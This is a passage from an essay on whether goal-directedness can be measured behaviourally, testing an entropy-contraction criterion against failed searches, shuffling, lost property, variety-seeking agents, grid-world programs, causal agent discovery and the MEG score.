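| Runs that reach the goal | Entropy at the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 | 2.25 |
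| 50% | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 2.97 | 0.03 |
| None | 2.81 | 0.19 |

Many predators fail more often than they succeed. When a predator succeeds one time in five, almost all the contraction disappears, although the animal hunts the same way as when it succeeds more often. A system that never succeeds shows slightly more contraction, but only because it always ends somewhere other than its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, quotes the philosopher Lowell Nissen's complaint that such theories are based on "trial and success" and leave out behaviour directed at goals that nobody reaches.

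A defender could group the knights with other people who look for cups, most of whom find one by asking around and trying one place after another. But an observer must already know what a knight is looking for to group him with the cup-seekers rather than with pilgrims, who may ride the same roads and question the same monks.

### A cat at a mousehole

Scheffler also imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat may be after a mouse, but its behaviour also fits other goals. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while the parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and we can't tell which from what happened.

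The usual reply is to ask what would have happened in other conditions, which works well when a search fails only through bad luck. In another of Scheffler's examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that never opens, but the dog would have gone out if the door had opened. This reply suits the contraction criterion, because a basin of attraction already includes starting states that may never occur.

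Tugby discusses cases in which the test gives the wrong answer. If it is freezing outside, the dog may feel the cold on its nose and stay in the cave. If the cat's owner brings salmon just as the mouse appears, the cat will ignore the mouse. Philosophers have met the same difficulty with dispositions such as fragility. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire, so no current would flow if somebody tested it.

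Adding "as long as the dog's goal does not change" is circular, because it uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. Adding "as long as nothing gets in the way" is empty, because it means only that the dog will leave unless something stops it.

The contraction criterion can avoid both additions by requiring only that the dog leave in most cases. Tugby mentions a similar proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who say that something has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. But somebody then has to decide how common freezing weather is among the possible cases, and a different choice could reverse the conclusion.

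This does not answer Scheffler's further objection that the reply produces too many goals. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would reliably go to it, so getting cream would also count as a goal of its crouching.

An observer can rule out cream as the cat's goal by varying what the cat does as well as what it finds. A cat that crouches at a mousehole is more likely to catch a mouse than one asleep in its basket, but no more likely to get cream. This comparison still uses only behaviour. The cream is a problem for the contraction criterion because that criterion ignores what the cat would have achieved by doing something else, not because it is a behavioural test.

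A crying baby's goal is harder to identify, because crying makes milk, play and a cuddle all more likely. A parent could offer each in turn and see which one stops the crying. If any of the three would stop it, perhaps the baby only wanted somebody to come.

### Faster than light

In 1984, the philosopher Douglas Ehring described a man trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Asking what would happen in other conditions doesn't help show that his behaviour is goal-directed, because the laws of physics rule out success in all of them.

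There is a contraction in this case, but the criterion gives the wrong goal. A ship that started from rest and kept accelerating hard enough for its crew to feel their normal weight would reach 99% of the speed of light after about seven years on Earth's clocks, then get closer and closer to 100% without reaching it. Ships that started at other speeds would end up in the same narrow range, so an observer using the criterion would conclude that Smith wants to travel slightly slower than light.

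Tugby tries to solve the problem by appealing to powers that a thing may never use. On this view, an unused thermostat would respond if conditions changed because it has the power to regulate temperature. Its goal is the outcome that power is directed towards, even if the outcome never occurs.

Critics ask how a power can be directed towards something that never happens. Tugby answers that it is directed towards a type of event, not a particular event. A cube of salt that stays dry for ever still has the power to dissolve, even though it never does. Following Plato, Tugby also holds that types exist even if nothing ever belongs to them, including some that physics rules out. A car could therefore have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface, and Smith's behaviour could be directed towards travelling faster than light.

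This does not extend easily to logically impossible goals, such as proving a false conjecture. Tugby leaves open whether anyone can really have such a goal, and suggests that if someone can, the goal may not rest on a power at all. That would be a large exception, since people tried for centuries to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, before mathematicians proved it impossible.

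The powers account also has trouble with ordinary goals. A cat has the power to catch mice, to catch birds and to drink cream, and something has to determine which power it is exercising when it crouches. Tugby discusses a doctor who is able both to heal and to murder, and holds that the doctor's benevolence makes healing the power being exercised. That is plausible, but it means that the goal depends on the doctor's character as well as the doctor's powers.

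An experimenter could investigate what Smith wants by faking success. If someone altered the speedometer to show a speed faster than light, Smith would presumably stop accelerating, then start again on discovering the trick. A convincing forgery would have the same effect on the knight, and a subtly flawed proof on someone trying to square the circle. The experimenter has to guess the goal before faking success, but can then test the guess by behaviour alone. Impossible goals are therefore a problem for any test that defines a goal by where a system ends up or would end up, but not for every behavioural test.

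### Reliable mistakes

If a thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too high, setting the dial to 20°C will bring the room to about 17°C. A working thermostat set to 17°C produces the same end state from the same starting states, so by this criterion both have the same goal. Bedau's animal, whose diseased body holds its blood at 95% water, raised the same problem. Barandiaran and Rama make the general point that if goals are simply attractors, nothing can ever make an error, because wherever a system settles is by definition its goal.

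Human infants make a similarly reliable mistake in an experiment devised by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult hides a toy in place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy in place B, again in full view. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A.

By the contraction criterion, these infants have the goal of reaching A. Other behavioural results that Barandiaran and Rama collect correct this conclusion, because they suggest that a habit is interfering with a search for the toy. The error becomes stronger the more often the infant has searched at A. Infants make fewer errors if they stand up for the B trials instead of sitting, and the classic error disappears at around 12 months.

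No such evidence is available for some faulty machines. Suppose the pointer on a thermostat's dial has slipped and shows 20 when the mechanism is set to 17. The thermostat behaves exactly like a working one set to 17, and is faulty only by the standard of its maker or user. This kind of malfunction counts against any test based on the system's behaviour alone. The standard has to come from somewhere else, such as the system's design, its evolutionary history or, as Bedau proposes, what is good for something.

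The alternative is to accept that the machine now has a different goal. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener took this view of a weapon that turns out to be directed at people its designer never meant to kill. The view is reasonable for a weapon but less reasonable for a bird of prey in another of Ehring's examples, which systematically misses its aim and usually only wounds its prey. Hardly anyone would say that the bird was getting what it wanted, since it would go hungry however reliably it wounded animals.

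### How a search begins and ends

Barandiaran and Rama still treat a goal as a kind of attractor, but they add conditions on the whole course of an action. The goal has to shape the action from the beginning. Someone who finds a 50-euro note while walking down the street was not walking in order to find it, though bending down to pick it up is goal-directed.

While acting, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and change its method if something blocks the way. Once it reaches the goal, it should move on to something else. If it fails, it may try again with small adjustments, look for another method, or give up and turn to something that makes sense given its other goals. Mindlessly repeating the same failed action does not count as goal-directed behaviour.

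Their main example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, goes to a shop that has run out, and finally gets some at a café. Each place is a means to finding ginger ale, which is a means to having the drink. If every way of getting ginger ale had failed, the guest could have tried another way of feeling at home at the party.

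The knight can meet all these conditions without finding the Grail. The knight sets out because of a vow to find it, takes another road when a bridge is down, and goes home with some regret after years of failure. Smith can meet them too. The memory-clearing loop does not, because it keeps writing zeros to memory that is already blank.

A definition that includes giving up is better than a purely dynamical one. In *The ground of optimization*, a system "dies" when it leaves its basin of attraction and no longer tends towards its target. That description does not distinguish a knight who sensibly gives up and goes home after ten years from one who falls off a cliff.

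However, an observer can't use these conditions to discover a goal, because nearly all of them refer to it. To tell whether the knight has adjusted a method or blindly repeated it, the observer must know what the method was for. Giving up can also be hard to distinguish from breaking down. Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that a machine that merely halts after failing shows no sign of having abandoned anything. They look for traces such as frustration or relief, and for a next activity that fits the agent's other goals.

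The conditions also require failure to matter to the agent itself, as part of a self-maintaining network of habits. This seems to exclude thermostats and torpedoes, however well they correct their errors. People who are confident that a homing torpedo has a goal will find the conditions too strict.

### What a dog will be doing in forty years

A failed search shows that a system can have a goal without reaching it. Conversely, some outcomes that a system did not seek are as narrow and reliable as any goal.

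Suppose a dog is equally likely to be in any of 128 patches of a garden, and soon ends up at the spot where it buried a bone. This removes 7 bits of uncertainty about its position. Suppose its heart is also equally likely to be beating at any of 128 rates. In forty years the dog will be dead and the rate will be zero, which also removes 7 bits, and more reliably. This convergence even survives perturbation, because a dog cured of one disease will eventually die of something else. Barandiaran and Rama point out that equating goals with attractors makes death the primary goal of every living thing.

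Flint proposes asking only where a system tends up to some time T. If T is an hour, this would exclude death as an end state. But the choice of T also determines which goal the observer finds. After ten minutes the dog is at the bone, and after six hours it is asleep in its basket. An observer who looked only at the six-hour mark would conclude that the bone played no part in the dog's behaviour.

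Many goals stop attracting an agent once it has reached them. An observer could allow for this by looking for states that every run passes through before T, instead of states where every run ends. These would include the bone, but also the back door if the dog always starts indoors.

A torpedo hits a ship and destroys itself at the same moment, so no choice of T can separate the two outcomes. Every run that ends in a hit also ends in the torpedo's destruction, and an observer who counts bits has no reason to call the hit the goal and the destruction a side effect. The powers account alone does not settle this either, since a torpedo's power to blow itself up is as real as its power to hit ships. Tugby limits goals to powers that are characteristic of the system, but deciding which of the two is characteristic requires already knowing what torpedoes are for.

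Comparing an agent with one that does nothing sometimes helps to tell the outcomes it seeks from those it doesn't. A dog that did nothing would never reach the bone, but it would die sooner, because it would not eat, drink or get out of the way of cars. The dog's behaviour therefore mostly postpones death. The comparison fails for a torpedo, which would not blow up if it did nothing, and for a Pacific salmon, which would not die from the effort of swimming upstream to spawn if it stayed at sea. Their behaviour hastens their end without aiming at it.

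### Blocking one outcome

A better method is to block one route to an outcome and see whether the system finds another. Sommerhoff's rat, for example, swam to the food when its maze was flooded.

The same method can show that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship and that its own destruction is a side effect. If an engineer replaces the explosive with ballast, the torpedo still steers towards the ship and does not turn towards the rocks to destroy itself there. If a net protects part of the hull, a torpedo with a good enough guidance system will go round it. By the same test, the dog's muddy paws are a side effect, because a dog wearing boots will dig up the bone without trying to get its paws dirty. The back door is only a means, because a dog that finds it locked will go out through the kitchen.

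Death seems to pass this test too, because the dog the vet cured still dies eventually. The test therefore has to require that the system change its behaviour when somebody blocks the outcome, and that the new behaviour bring the outcome about. Death fails this requirement because the dog eats, sleeps and avoids traffic after its cure just as it did before.

Even in this form, the test does not show that a system has goals. A dammed stream can pass it, because the water rises until it flows downhill by another route. Failing the test is also weak evidence that a system lacks goals. A simple torpedo may push against a net until its fuel runs out, but most people would still say that it was trying to hit the ship.

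The test works best when people already agree that a system has a goal and want to know which of its reliable outcomes is that goal. It uses only behaviour, so side effects and the choice of when to look are problems for the contraction criterion, not for every behavioural test. It cannot separate outcomes that necessarily occur together. A chess player who wins also makes an opponent lose, and no experimenter can block one without blocking the other. If the player mainly wants to see this opponent beaten, the evidence will have to come from outside the game, for instance from how pleased the player is when somebody else beats that opponent.

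## Shuffling cards, returning lost property and making money

A card dealer can succeed at shuffling every time and still leave the order of the cards less certain than it was. Restricting the contraction criterion to agents that succeed would therefore exclude the knight who never finds the Grail, but it wouldn't resolve the dealer's case.

A new deck comes in a fixed order, so its entropy is zero. A dealer who shuffles thoroughly makes all 52! (about 8 × 10⁶⁷) possible orders equally likely, which raises the entropy to about 226 bits. A riffle shuffle cuts the deck in two and interleaves the halves. One bit for each position in the shuffled deck, showing which half its card came from, is enough to specify the result, so each riffle adds at most 52 bits and the dealer needs at least five riffles. If some cards stick together, or a player glimpses the bottom card, the dealer shuffles again.

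Shuffling raises the deck's entropy because that is the dealer's goal, whereas Samengo inferred from this kind of flexibility that entropy must fall. If the deck comes from an earlier game and could already be in any order, its entropy stays at 226 bits.

### Keeping things apart

A clerk in a lost-property office has a goal, but achieving it leads different starting states to different end states. Suppose the office has 128 objects on 128 numbered shelves, and the clerk sends each one to its owner at one of 128 different addresses. For an object picked at random, uncertainty about its location is 7 bits both before and after, and anyone with the clerk's list can work out from the address which shelf the object came from. The test works here if we instead record whether the object is with its owner, just as it worked for the torpedo when we recorded the gap.

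Work that preserves things can even prevent a contraction. Suppose a library owns 1,024 different manuscripts. A fire would turn them all into much the same ash, reducing the uncertainty about the text on a given shelf from 10 bits to zero. A conservator who keeps every manuscript legible leaves the uncertainty at 10 bits, so by the contraction criterion the fire is more goal-directed than the conservator.

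The defender can answer that the observer should vary the damage as well as the text. If each manuscript may have any of 1,024 kinds of damage, and the conservator can repair them all, the entropy falls from 20 bits to 10. That is a good answer, but the observer must already know that the conservator wants to remove the damage and keep the text.

Somebody who always wants more money has no final state to reach. Suppose such people are equally likely to start with any whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,000, and after years of work and luck are equally likely to have any whole number up to a million. Nearly all of them are richer, but the entropy of a person's balance has risen from about 10 bits to about 20. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says this goal has "no fixed point but rather a continuous gradient", but still counts the person and the economy together as an optimizing system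 whose target is a high bank balance.

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small relative to the basin. If the observer counts balances, the money-maker's target is not small, because there are only about a million balances below a million pounds and no limit to the number above. The target is small if the observer weights each balance by how many people have it. The review beneath Flint's essay suggests grading states from worse to better rather than dividing them into targets and non-targets. This suits the money-maker, but a system would then count as goal-directed if it moved up a scale, whether or not its outcomes converged. For example, a savings account with a fixed rate of interest would qualify from every starting balance above zero.

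### Agents that seek variety

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour in general is to have the widest possible variety of future actions and states. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. On this view, food and safety matter only because they let an agent keep moving. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this as reversing the usual view that curiosity evolved to help agents obtain rewards.

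The principle gives each state s a value V, which is the average over possible futures of

Σₜ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

Here H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the state that follows the chosen action. The weights α and β determine how much each entropy counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only smooth measure that favours rare steps over common ones and adds up across steps.

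A dead agent can only stay where it is, so death has a value of zero. When β is zero and actions have predictable results, the best policy is to choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV/α), where V is the value of the state it leads to. Suppose α is 1, γ is 0.9 and a living agent always has nine actions. A life without danger then has a value of ln 9 / (1 − 0.9), or about 22. If one of the nine actions is fatal on a single occasion, even an agent whose only objective is variety will choose it with a probability of only about 1 in 3 billion.

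In one simulation, a variety-seeking agent moved around four rooms with a food source in each. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it had none left. It visited all four rooms, while an agent rewarded for surviving and eating spent most of its time beside one food source. The researchers made the second agent act at random often enough that both lived equally long. An agent that moved entirely at random died before exploring much. When the variety-seeking agent was close to food and nearly out of energy, it stopped varying its movements and went straight to the food.

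In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. It often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The variety-seeking mouse ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, so the direction had an entropy of about 1 bit. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. When its food was far away, a simulated four-legged robot walked directly to it, then wandered off in various directions after eating.

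*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tested the principle on a grid of 25 squares with two food sources that were sometimes empty. The variety-seeking agent could store 30 units of energy. It explored when it had more than about 15 units and headed for food when it had less. The paper compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents look for states that are both preferred and informative. When the two were set to have similar lifespans, the variety-seeking agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. At its most cautious setting, the active inference agent lived longer but stayed near one source, and the entropy of its position was only about 1 bit.

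If the variety-seeking agent is hungry and equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, and it soon reaches one of the two with food, the entropy of its position falls by at least 3.6 bits. An observer using the contraction criterion would therefore conclude that the agent's goal is to eat. But the agent eats as a means to seeking variety, and it leaves the food once it has enough energy.

Staying alive involves no contraction, because every agent that ends up alive also started alive. The target set is the same as the basin, as it was for the ordinary bottle cap. This applies even if a defender replies that survival is the agent's real goal, on the grounds that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say the principle contains it as an implicit constraint.

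The principle also causes difficulty for other behavioural tests. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that in open space, without dangers or limits on energy, an agent maximizes variety by choosing every action with equal probability. An observer could not tell this agent from one that moves at random and has no goal. Adding a wall, a predator or a shortage of food would reveal the difference.

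### Unpredictability inside the body

Irruption theory, proposed by the cognitive scientist Tom Froese, also links goals to rising entropy, but in the body instead of in the outcome. In *Irruption Theory*, Froese (2023) assumes that people's motives affect what their bodies do and that no instrument can detect a motive as such. He concludes that motives must show up as bodily changes that earlier physical conditions do not fully determine. He hypothesises that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it.

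In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami extend the idea to goal-directed behaviour in general. They predict that such behaviour involves a local increase in the unpredictability of the body's processes, which nudges the organism towards its goal, though they call this speculation.

The evidence so far is mostly earlier findings that Froese reinterprets. Brain activity is less varied in dreamless sleep and more varied under psychedelic drugs, and random fluctuations increase around the time people start a voluntary movement. The finding about movement is the most relevant, but it also fits the view that ordinary noise in the brain helps trigger movements.

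The findings about sleep and drugs concern consciousness more than goals. *The entropic brain today* (Carhart-Harris, 2026) reviews evidence that brain entropy is high in psychedelic states, dreaming sleep and early psychosis, and low under anaesthesia. But a dreaming person is not obviously more goal-directed than a person who is awake and repairing a watch.

The drug results are also mixed. According to *LSD flattens the hierarchy of directed information flow in fast whole-brain dynamics*, most of the earlier studies reanalysed the same two datasets, and a study with new data found that psilocybin had no significant effect on seven of 12 measures of entropy. These studies also measured how varied brain activity was, whereas Froese and colleagues expect an increase in how fast the brain produces entropy.

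Some tasks make brain activity less varied. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* describes an experiment in which people picked out pictures of animals. The complexity of their brain waves dropped, and the drop was greatest about half a second after a picture appeared. The theory can now account for this. According to Closer To Truth's *Froese's Irruption Theory*, a summary that Froese checked in February 2026, acting raises local entropy while perceiving lowers it. But most tasks involve both, so unless the theory predicts which effect will be larger, it could fit almost any result.

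Even if Froese is right, the outcomes of an action could still converge. A person's hand may reach the same glass every time while the brain activity behind the movement becomes less predictable. The theory would be a problem only for a version of the criterion that counts the states of the whole body.

### Renaming the outcome

The best defence of the criterion against the examples of the dealer, the clerk and the money-maker is to describe their outcomes differently. Every deck ends up shuffled, every object ends up returned, and nearly everyone who works hard enough at making money ends up richer. Under these descriptions, many starting states still lead to one end state.

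Part of this contraction comes from describing the start and the end in different ways. The table uses the same description for both.

| Pursuit | What the observer records | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling new decks | Order of the cards | 0 | 226 |
| | Shuffled or not | 0 | 0 |
| Returning lost property | Where the object is | 7 | 7 |
| | Returned or not | 0 | 0 |
| Making money | Balance in pounds | 10 | 20 |
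| | Richer than at the start or not | 0 | Near 0 |

None of the entropies falls. Every new deck starts unshuffled and every lost object starts unreturned, so the observer is no more uncertain about these labels at the start than at the end. The observer could add enough already shuffled decks for the entropy to start at 1 bit and fall to zero. That isn't possible for the money-maker, because nobody can begin richer than they were at the start.

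If we let the defender count starting states in detail but end states by label, every process passes the test. For any set of starting states, we can give a single label to all the end states they lead to.

Flint does not count a billiard table as an optimizing system, but it can easily meet this requirement. Suppose 1,024 starting states lead to 1,024 different resting layouts, and an observer calls the set of these layouts K. Every start then leads to K, and if K counts as one end state, uncertainty falls from 10 bits to zero. If somebody nudges a ball and the balls stop in a layout outside K, the observer can add that layout to K too.

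Flint similarly counts both a pruned tree and an unpruned one as reaching the target. The nudged billiard balls also stop in a different arrangement, but Flint takes this to show that they have no target. There may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it has to come from a rule about which outcomes an observer may group together.

One such rule is to count the detailed states inside the target, as Flint's definition does when it requires the target set to be smaller than the basin. K contains 1,024 layouts, as many as there were starts, so it is not a contraction. (Friction does narrow the range of the balls' speeds, as noted earlier, but that is a different target.)

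Unfortunately, the same rule excludes the dealer. Suppose "shuffled" covers every order except the conspicuously regular ones, meaning those that a computer program could print using at least 20 bits fewer than the usual 226. Such short programs are so few that at most about one or two orders in a million are regular. The target therefore includes almost every order, so the contraction is at most about two millionths of a bit.

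Even this definition of "shuffled" is not quite right. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce the original order as any other, and if it did, the dealer would still have shuffled the deck properly. Whether a deck is shuffled depends on how it got into its order and what the players know about that order, so no list of final orders can define it.

### Limits on renaming

The defender could allow only short descriptions, for example by requiring the description of a target to take fewer bits than the fall in entropy it explains. This excludes K, because listing 1,024 unrelated layouts takes thousands of bits and explains a fall of only 10 bits. "Shuffled" and "returned" are much shorter. But "all the balls are at rest" is also short, and if "richer than before" is acceptable, so is "older than before", which everything becomes. The length of a description also depends on the language, so if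 billiards players had a word for K, its description would be as short as "shuffled".

Another limit would be to make the observer choose what to record before watching. This would help because K would soon fail on new starting states not used to define it. But an observer who chose to record the order of the cards would still reject the dealer, while one who chose "shuffled or not" would accept the dealer if some of the decks started out shuffled. To choose well, the observer has to guess what the dealer is trying to do. Using one fixed list of variables for every system would avoid the guess, but a list of only the positions of separate objects would miss the torpedo, whose goal is a relation between objects.

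The most promising limit is to accept a renamed outcome only if treating it as a goal improves prediction. A gust of wind can also scatter a sorted deck into an unpredictable order, but if the deck is in a closed box, only the dealer will open it. An observer who knows that the dealer wants a shuffled deck can predict this, and also that a dealer with an injured hand will use a machine or ask somebody else to shuffle. Calling K the goal of the billiard table doesn't help an observer predict anything about the next game.

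Even so, the verdict depends on what the observer knows, as it did under Yudkowsky's condition for the bottle cap. The dealer and the wind also differ in how they respond to the closed box, not in how widely the cards are scattered at the end.

Even with these limits, the claim that entropy falls whenever a system reaches its goal is false. The dealer is working on the order of the cards, and the entropy of that order rises. Moving the boundary of the system, as Samengo allows, might reveal a fall somewhere else, but the entropy of the card order would still rise. A criterion based on target sets can include the clerk if it allows relations, and the money-maker if it weights balances by how common they are. In both cases, somebody has to choose the variables first, and we choose "object and owner together" over "object on its shelf" because we already know what a lost-property clerk is meant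 to do.

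## Two grid-world agents with the same behaviour

Two systems can pass through the same states and still seem to differ in whether they have a goal, even after an observer has decided what to record. For example, two programs might each move a counter on a five-by-five grid by choosing up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves the counter where it is.

The first program, the rule-follower, chooses up in every cell below the top row and right in every cell of the top row. The second, the planner, stores a map of the grid with a goal marked in the top-right corner. It works out a shortest route and follows it, going up before right when both moves lie on a shortest route. In the corner, both programs keep choosing right, so the counter stays against the wall.

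Both programs move the counter from any of the 25 starting cells to the same corner, so the entropy of its position falls by log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. Both also bring it to the corner if somebody pushes it off course. They are therefore equally goal-directed by the contraction criterion, although most people would say that only the planner is trying to reach the corner.

### Moving the goal and adding a wall

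If somebody moves the goal and updates the planner's map, the planner goes to the new place, while the rule-follower still goes to the top-right corner. The table assumes that the counter and the goal start in independently chosen cells.

| What the observer records | Entropy before | After, rule-follower | After, planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter's cell | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| The counter's cell and the goal's cell | 9.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
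| The gap between counter and goal | 6.0 | 4.6 | 0 |

The first row favours the rule-follower, and the second doesn't distinguish it from the planner. Only the gap favours the planner, as it did for the torpedo.

If the goal is moved back to the top-right corner and the cell to its left is blocked, the planner, with an updated map, reaches the corner from all 24 remaining cells. The rule-follower succeeds only from the five cells of the right-hand column, and otherwise gets stuck beside the block or under it. Its entropy still falls by 3.3 bits, so it is hard to tell from the size of the drop that it now fails from 19 of the 24 starts.

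### Succeeding without knowing the world

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote the review beneath *The ground of optimization* that called the clause about perturbations redundant. Her more serious objection is that Flint's definition leaves out learning. For Kosoy, agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer a class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in.

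Kosoy thinks the omission matters in practice. Anyone who used Flint's definition to mark out the risks from AI would also have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, because bacteria tend towards infection and a warming climate towards higher temperatures. These dangers need very different solutions.

The planner is not yet an agent by Kosoy's standard, because somebody had to tell it about the block. If its map is out of date, it makes the same moves as the rule-follower and gets stuck from the same 19 cells. A third program, the learner, could mark any cell it bumped into as blocked, then plan again. It would reach the corner from all 24 cells without being told about the block.

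A defender of the contraction criterion can account for much of this by treating the grid's layout and the stored map as parts of the starting state and varying them independently. The learner then reaches its goal from a broader set of starting states than the planner does.

But a marble also reaches the lowest point of any smooth bowl, without prior information about which bowl it is in. Kosoy would presumably want a more varied class of worlds than smooth bowls. The review sets no minimum for how varied the class must be, so its requirement is as imprecise as the word "broad" in the original criterion.

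### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

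Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will switch.

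Further experiments reveal the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops responding to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments can identify which variables are decisions and which are goals, but they assume that every agent responds optimally to every change, and real animals may respond slowly or badly.

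The test separates the two programs. Suppose somebody rewires the controls so that choosing right moves the counter left. The rule-follower now ends in the wrong corner, the top left, from all 25 starts, and its entropy still falls by 4.6 bits. A planner that knows about the rewiring chooses left and reaches the top right. The memory-clearing loop also fails the test, since it would keep issuing the same instruction even if that instruction started writing ones.

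I think the comparison is fair, even though somebody changed the numbers in the planner's memory to reflect the rewiring and could equally have changed the rule-follower's table of moves. A person needs to know only how the grid works to update the planner's map, but to correct the rule-follower's table they must also know which corner it is supposed to reach and work out how to get there, which the planner does for itself.

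It is harder to decide where the system ends. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater that somebody has altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would not adapt to the change, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat a program trained by reward in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy is generally not one once it is frozen.

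By the same reasoning, the rule-follower together with its programmer would count as an agent. A homing torpedo on its own would not, because it would turn away from the ship if somebody crossed the wires to its rudder. Anyone who thinks the torpedo itself has a goal will find the test too strict.

### Predicting the moves

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a score for how goal-directed a system is, rather than a yes-or-no answer. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is high when assuming the system has a certain goal predicts its choices much better than random guessing.

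The calculation starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the proposed goal. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, the method finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. This gives a range of models, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing about the system except how successful it is. The score comes from the model that best predicts what the system does:

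MEG = max E[Σ (log p(d) − log(1/n))]

Here d is a decision the system makes, n is the number of options it had, and p(d) is the probability the model assigns to that decision. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, the sum is over all its decisions, and the maximum is over the models.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal chance, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the score is about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

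Suppose the counter starts in the centre of the grid and makes four moves, and the proposed goal is to finish in the top-right corner. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of moves, the six with two ups and two rights succeed. The most random model that always succeeds gives each of these six a probability of 1/6, while random guessing gives each a probability of 1/256. Both programs go up twice and then right twice, so both score log₂(256/6), or 5.4 bits.

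MEG gives the same score to any two systems that make the same choices in the same situations, however they arrive at those choices, so it can't distinguish the two programs in the fixed grid.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. The score is zero if the system behaves randomly or if its decisions cannot affect the utility. It reaches its maximum when the system follows the only optimal policy. That maximum would be 8 bits here, but the programs score lower because there are six ways to succeed.

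Because the multiplier can be negative, a system that always avoids an outcome scores as high as one that always brings it about. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two cases.

The test of the measure used a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. An agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for the reward built into the grid and 26.1 for the best utility function a search found. Both scores fell close to zero as the agent's actions became more random.

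A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score of an optimal agent for the built-in reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger goal is easier and so is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the built-in reward did. With the one-square goal, however, the search reached only 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the built-in reward, so the search can miss the best utility function.

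### When the grid varies

Suppose the goal is now equally likely to be in any of the four corners, and somebody marks it on the planner's map each time. The counter still starts in the centre and makes four moves.

| Proposed goal | Rule-follower, in bits | Planner, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the marked corner | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Reach the top-right corner | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Reach any corner | 3.4 | 3.4 |

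Varying the goal shows which goal best fits each program, but it doesn't show that the rule-follower is less goal-directed. The rule-follower gets the same top score as the planner, but for a different goal.

The observer can lower that score only by making the rule-follower miss the top-right corner. Suppose the goal stays there, but in half the runs someone rewires the controls so that the command for right moves the agent left, and gives the planner the new mapping. The rule-follower's score for reaching the top-right corner falls to 1.7 bits, while the planner's remains 5.4.

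This works only if the observer restricts which goals to consider. The rule-follower scores 4.4 bits for the goal of reaching either top corner, but the full 5.4 for the goal of reaching the top-right corner when the controls are normal and the top-left when they are not. MacDermott and colleagues recognize the general problem. If a utility function may refer to a system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They suggest leaving actions out of the utility function or penalizing complicated utility functions. Leaving actions out does not exclude the goal that changes with the controls, but penalizing complicated functions might.

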